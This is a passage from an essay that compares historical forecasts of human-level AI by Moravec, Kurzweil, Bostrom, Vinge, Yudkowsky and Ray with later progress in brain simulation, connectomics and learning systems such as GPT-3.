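| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion |
| Source of the connections | Statistical rules from anatomy | Brain scans that show bundles of fibers |
| Computer | Japan's K computer | 14,012 graphics processors |
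| Time to simulate one second | 578 seconds | 65 to 119 seconds |

Both simulations used simplified neurons, and the second had fewer than 50 trillion synapses, while low estimates for the human brain are around 100 trillion. The researchers tuned the second simulation until it roughly reproduced a person's brain scans. Such scans average the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so many different networks could match them.

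The cerebellum simulation is a useful check on the brain-compute estimates. The K computer could perform 1.13 × 10^16 operations per second, slightly more than Merkle's figure for the whole brain, yet it ran a simplified cerebellum 578 times slower than real time. A similar machine would need about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second to run it in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a simplified mouse neuron, 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second, implies a much smaller requirement. At the lower rate, 68 billion neurons would need only 2 × 10^16 operations per second.

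Most of this roughly 300-fold gap probably comes from moving data, since processors wait for memory and for signals from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors, not raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Their 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron would come to at least 1.3 × 10^15 bytes for a human brain, 13 times Moravec's figure. The forecasters were therefore too optimistic about hardware for emulation, but for a reason that has little to do with how complex neurons are.

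### Kurzweil's thirty years

In 2001 Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by 2031. The table below shows how much data researchers had for such models by the end of 2025.

| | Neurons | Share mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
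| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen much more slowly than Kurzweil's reliance on a yearly doubling in scanning would suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it fell from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every five years over nearly 40 years. Recording from living neurons improved faster. The rate of data collection rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every two and a half years.

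At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Both figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would take up at least 2 × 10^21 bytes, 20 million times Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. Better methods could change these estimates a great deal. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, also reveals some of the proteins that electron microscopes miss.

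How wrong Kurzweil was depends on what he meant by a detailed model. If he meant a program that imitates what a region does, like Watts's hearing programs, the models that predict activity in mouse visual cortex are real progress. But nearly all the good models are of sensory areas, as they were in 2001, and researchers are unlikely to have modeled several hundred human regions by 2031. If he meant a model accurate enough to copy a person's brain, nobody has one for any region.

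Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will remain impossible, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes reach only small areas. Anyone copying a human brain would then have to infer how its cells behave from their structure and molecules, examined after death. Researchers hope to learn the rules for this inference from worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that such rules, learned in one species, work in another.

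## Forecasts of human-level AI that did not need a copied brain

Most 1990s forecasts of human-level AI relied on faster computers and better programs, and did not require anyone to simulate a nervous system. Forecasters disagreed about how much those programs would draw on neuroscience. The failure to emulate even a worm is therefore weak evidence against most of these forecasts, but some of the other doubts matter more.

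Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, including improving its ability to do so. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, but he meant these as project deadlines, not as the most likely dates.

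| | Brain-compute estimate | Knowledge of how the brain works | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Essential for the AI route | Little | Not needed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Essential for the date | What groups of about a thousand neurons do | Not needed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Essential for the date | A few learning rules and a starting architecture | Not needed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2001 | Essential for the hardware date | Models of several hundred regions, though he allowed other routes | A proposed route in 1999, optional by 2001 |
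| Yudkowsky, about 2000 | Not used to set the date | How minds are organized, but not how neurons work | Not needed |

### Who needed a computing estimate

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil got their hardware dates from brain-compute estimates, so doubts about neurons delay those dates by the number of years calculated earlier. They also needed a reason to think hardware had been holding AI back, and Bostrom took one from Moravec. AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets had shrunk about as fast as computers had improved, so for several decades they worked with about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain.

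The doubt about single neurons was most damaging to Vinge's forecast. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine agreed with Moravec that hardware parity with the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this second group was right, superhuman machines might never arrive.

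The largest computers of 1992 performed between 10^10 and 10^11 operations per second, so a factor of ten billion puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21. That is a little below the figure for replacing every neuron with a seven-layer network. The fastest supercomputer of 2023 was still roughly 100 to 1,000 times too slow, but a gap of that size doesn't imply "never". Vinge drew that conclusion because he thought engineers could not keep improving hardware without intelligent machines to automate the design work, and he expected progress to level off in the early 2000s. Instead, supercomputers became more than 250,000 times faster between 1997 and 2020.

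Vinge also described routes that relied less on matching the brain. Large computer networks and their users might together become intelligent, biologists might improve the human intellect, or people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. He thought the last was probably much easier than AI, because people already have the hardest parts. Only its most ambitious version depended on detailed neuroscience. A link that sent 100 bits a second into the brain might not need precisely chosen neurons, he wrote, but sending a million bits a second through the optic nerve would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system.

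Yudkowsky did not specify how much computing a seed AI would need. His plan allowed that the project might already have a powerful enough machine, might rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars, or might have to wait for a better one. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he treated each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation and concluded that the brain was far more powerful than any computer of the time, but he did not use this to calculate a date. He expected a machine to make up some of the difference by running long sequences of simple steps quickly, since a neuron can fire only about 200 times a second.

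### Who needed to understand the brain

Moravec wanted programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons, which required either knowing what the groups do or finding a program that could learn it. He had noticed that programmers wrote robot software by hand when it took up a few hundred thousand bytes, but by the time it reached tens of millions of bytes, most of its content came from examples. Companies spent months or years training programs to understand speech, then gave every customer a copy that was already trained, as they now do with AI models. Learning from examples also weakens the objection that nobody knew what most brain circuits do, because a program can learn a task without its programmers knowing how people perform it.

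Bostrom wanted a network that would learn as a child does, from people and objects. Besides hardware, it needed sensory input, rules for changing its connections with experience, and a suitable initial structure. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the input. He started the learning rules with Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. He thought the brain must also learn from rewards, and perhaps in ways not yet discovered.

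He worried more about the brain's initial structure. If every mental ability relied on its own complicated inborn circuit, imitating the brain's learning would not be enough. Besides the evidence against this from ferrets and Braille readers, he pointed out that the cortex looks much the same across regions and even species. He also thought that humans had outpaced other animals too recently for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into the human cortex.

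Bostrom himself raised the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but lack human language and abstract thought. He answered that the difference might be small, perhaps just an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships. That is possible, but then a builder with the right learning rules and enough hardware could still fail because of one small missing ingredient that nobody had identified.

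The experiments on dendrites barely affect Bostrom's plan, because he did not care whether his artificial neurons resembled real ones. Ignorance of how the brain learns is a bigger problem for it. He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about learning by about 2012, but by then they had not found a set of rules that would let a machine learn what a child learns.

Kurzweil's plan depended the most on neuroscience. He wrote that the brain "is not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions with different kinds of neurons, signals and wiring. He planned to program the methods each region uses, replacing whole clusters of neurons with efficient substitutes where possible. The lack of measurements of cells and chemistry is therefore a bigger problem for his plan than for Bostrom's. But he allowed for other routes to human-level AI, and his own work on pattern recognition used neural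 networks and other methods that learn. If nobody has modeled the brain's regions by 2030, his plan will have failed, but his forecast of human-level AI could still come true.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Bostrom about simplicity. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence comes from many specialized parts working together, and he blamed "physics envy" for the search for a single explanatory principle. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He thought designers could depart from the brain, but had to know what each part contributed before leaving it out. For example, he cited evidence that the brain's machinery for recognizing faces, which looks like a human peculiarity, is also used to become expert at other fine visual distinctions.

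Yudkowsky's plan avoided the need to measure synapses but required a theory of how a mind works, which Horgan's interviewees said nobody had. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," but nobody built a human-level AI from it. Self-improvement could not replace such a theory, since by 2002 he thought it would yield little until a program already had considerable general intelligence.

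### A skeptic who left room for alien AI

Ray distinguished between computing power, computing performance and computing like a human, which allows someone to reject copying the brain without rejecting AI. Ray expected the computing power to come but was unsure about the performance.

His doubt about performance came from software engineering. The largest programs had tens of millions of lines of code, and satellites, space probes and operating systems were already failing at what he called alarming rates. He doubted that people could manage programs ten or a hundred times as large, and he saw no evidence that anyone would ever design intelligent software. His worry was reasonable for programs that people write line by line.

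Ray hoped that evolution might get around this limit. He proposed "wildlife reserves" where self-reproducing programs would run on spare processor time and might evolve into useful or even intelligent ones. He admitted that results so far were poor, since no evolving program had contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. AI researchers later also avoided writing complex programs by hand, but they mostly used learning instead of evolution.

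Ray also rejected the milder proposal of creating an AI by reverse engineering the brain. He held that this was impossible because intelligence in a computer would have to use fundamentally different structures. To illustrate this, he imagined giving a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water to robots who had never seen living things. They might think of making tiny switches from these materials, but never neurons. The story makes it plausible that the best design depends on the material, but it doesn't show that a design borrowed from another material can't work.

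### Brain estimates as training costs

Training a modern AI system can take far more computing than running it, so brain-compute estimates were later put to a new use. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith explained that his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his analysis to study when people could afford to train different kinds of AI. He noted that Moravec and Kurzweil had used such estimates differently.

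Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used several biological quantities to estimate the computing needed to train a transformative AI, one with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Her lowest anchor was the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations. Her highest anchor was the computing done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between them were estimates for an artificial network that uses about as much computing as a brain, assuming its need for training data grows with size as it does in existing networks. She then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and spending to estimate when somebody could afford each total. Her median date was around 2050, but in 2022 she moved it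 to 2040.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. Hardware growth alone would take 56 to 85 years to close that gap at Bostrom's doubling times. The doubts about neurons also remain relevant, because the lifetime anchor would be two million times as high if matching a brain took 2 × 10^21 operations per second instead of 10^15.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticized the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that engineers would use computing power differently from brains or evolution, so the amount used by either cannot show how much engineers will need. That depends on which algorithms they discover, which cannot be learned from biology. He also cited "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median forecast did. In 1993 Vinge had mentioned the same complaint from the writer Charles Platt and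 given definite years because of it.

Yudkowsky's argument is a strong objection to treating a biological figure as the minimum that AI requires, but a weaker one to treating that figure as enough. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's report to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. The amount of computing required also remained in dispute. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky has claimed that human-level AI needs very little, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was several orders of magnitude above the post's estimate.

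Kokotajlo (2021) disputed the doubters' reasoning in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argued that the complexity of brains is poor evidence that AI is far away, because much of it may serve purposes that a machine doesn't have, or may just be how evolution happened to solve the problem. Someone in the 1890s could similarly have concluded, wrongly, that powered flight was far off because birds are intricate, efficient and poorly understood. The Wright brothers' airplane could not heal itself or live on seeds, but it flew in 1903, once engines were light and powerful enough.

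The comparison with flight is a good answer to arguments from complexity alone, but it doesn't establish that computing power plays the same role in AI that engine power played in flight. The Wrights could measure lift and thrust, so they knew roughly how far they had to go, but AI researchers had no such measure for intelligence. The Wrights also took an idea for steering from the way birds twist their wings, and Bostrom hoped to use neuroscience in much the same way.

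### Learning without the brain's rules

AI research since 2012 has been a rough test of these forecasts. Learning systems improved enormously without anyone emulating a brain. These systems used backpropagation to learn, a method Bostrom had doubted. He wrote that it was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well".

Backpropagation works backward from a network's mistakes. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, the first of strength 2 and the second of strength 3. The output is 6, but the right answer is 5. A small increase in the first strength would raise the output by three times that increase, because the second connection multiplies it by 3, and a small increase in the second would raise the output by twice that increase. The program reduces the strengths in proportion to these effects, for example to 1.97 and 2.98, which brings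 the output down to about 5.87. It repeats this for every connection over a huge number of examples.

Bostrom noted that the method is biologically unrealistic. In the example, the right change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second, and neuroscientists have not established how a synapse could get information about the strength of synapses further along.

Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 artificial neurons to recognize photographs, and it easily won the year's main image-recognition contest. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Training it took about six operations per number for each of 300 billion words and word fragments, or 3 × 10^23 operations in all. The fastest supercomputer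 of 1997 would have needed more than 6,000 years to do this. Bostrom was right that training large networks takes enormous amounts of computation, but he did not expect better hardware to make backpropagation practical for them.

Bostrom had also objected that backpropagation needs somebody to specify the error in every output, which seemed possible only for specialized tasks. Language models avoid most of this work because they learn to predict the next word of a text, and the text contains the right answer. Developers then train them further with human ratings or automatic checks of their answers. This further training resembles the learning from reward that Bostrom thought would be needed alongside Hebb's rule.

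Neuroscience did contribute some ideas to AI. The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one, and the layout of many image-recognition networks goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries in the cat's visual cortex. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, was based much less on the brain. Ray was therefore right that AI could develop in its own way, though he was wrong if he meant that nothing taken from brains could be useful in a computer.

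### What these systems can do

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Earlier that year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Participants exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. This result does not settle Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which requires two-hour interviews. AI systems have improved since then.

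The Turing test result also complicates Ray's third category. He was sure that AI would not be like human intelligence, but these programs learn from text that people wrote and can sound very much like them. The test is evidence only about behavior, though, so the programs may still compute quite differently from humans.

People disagree about whether such abilities amount to general intelligence. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that general intelligence had already arrived in an early form, because one model could handle a very wide range of topics and tasks. François Chollet had argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong test, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. By that standard people have had a large advantage. A child encounters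 perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while GPT-3 trained on more than a thousand times as many. Kurzweil had complained in 2001 that once a machine achieves a goal of AI, people stop calling it AI. That does happen, but Chollet's standard is not just a case of this, since he proposed it in advance.

Whoever is right, solving olympiad problems doesn't require simulating a brain, because some programs solve them without doing so. If today's methods still lack something that people have, it might depend on biological details, but so far this is only a possibility.

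Companies spent billions of dollars on learning systems while few people worked on brain emulation, so the outcome does not show which route would have been faster with equal effort. Developers of language models also avoided the need to copy brains partly by training the models to imitate the enormous amount of writing that human brains had already produced.

### Why this does not confirm the computing estimates

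The history of backpropagation supports Moravec's claim that computing power was holding AI back. Researchers popularized the method in 1986, and much of what they still needed was faster hardware and more data. But this does not show that 10^14 or any other estimate of the brain's computing power was correct.

Comparing GPT-3's computing with estimates of the brain's settles little. GPT-3 needed about 3.5 × 10^11 operations to produce one word or word fragment. At ten a second, which is faster than people normally talk, it would have used 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain and less than a thousandth of Merkle's. But GPT-3 could not see or move and made mistakes that few adults would make, so nobody can say what fraction of a brain's work it was doing. The comparison is no clearer for training, which took about three times as much computing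 as a brain does in thirty years on Moravec's estimate, but only a thirtieth as much on Merkle's.

Cheap hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10^14 operations per second is a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI, and notes that the RTX 4090, a gaming card, can do 8.3 × 10^13. The card went on sale in 2022 for $1,600. A commenter objected that it reaches that speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse, with most synapses inactive at any moment, so by this objection a program that imitated the brain's activity would run much more slowly on the card.

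Capable AI also appeared in the 2020s, the decade in which Moravec and Kurzweil had expected computers to match the brain's computing power. But companies trained it on thousands of processors, not on the $1,000 machines in those forecasts. The timing is also a poor test of their estimates of the brain's computing power, because even a large error would shift the expected date by relatively few years.
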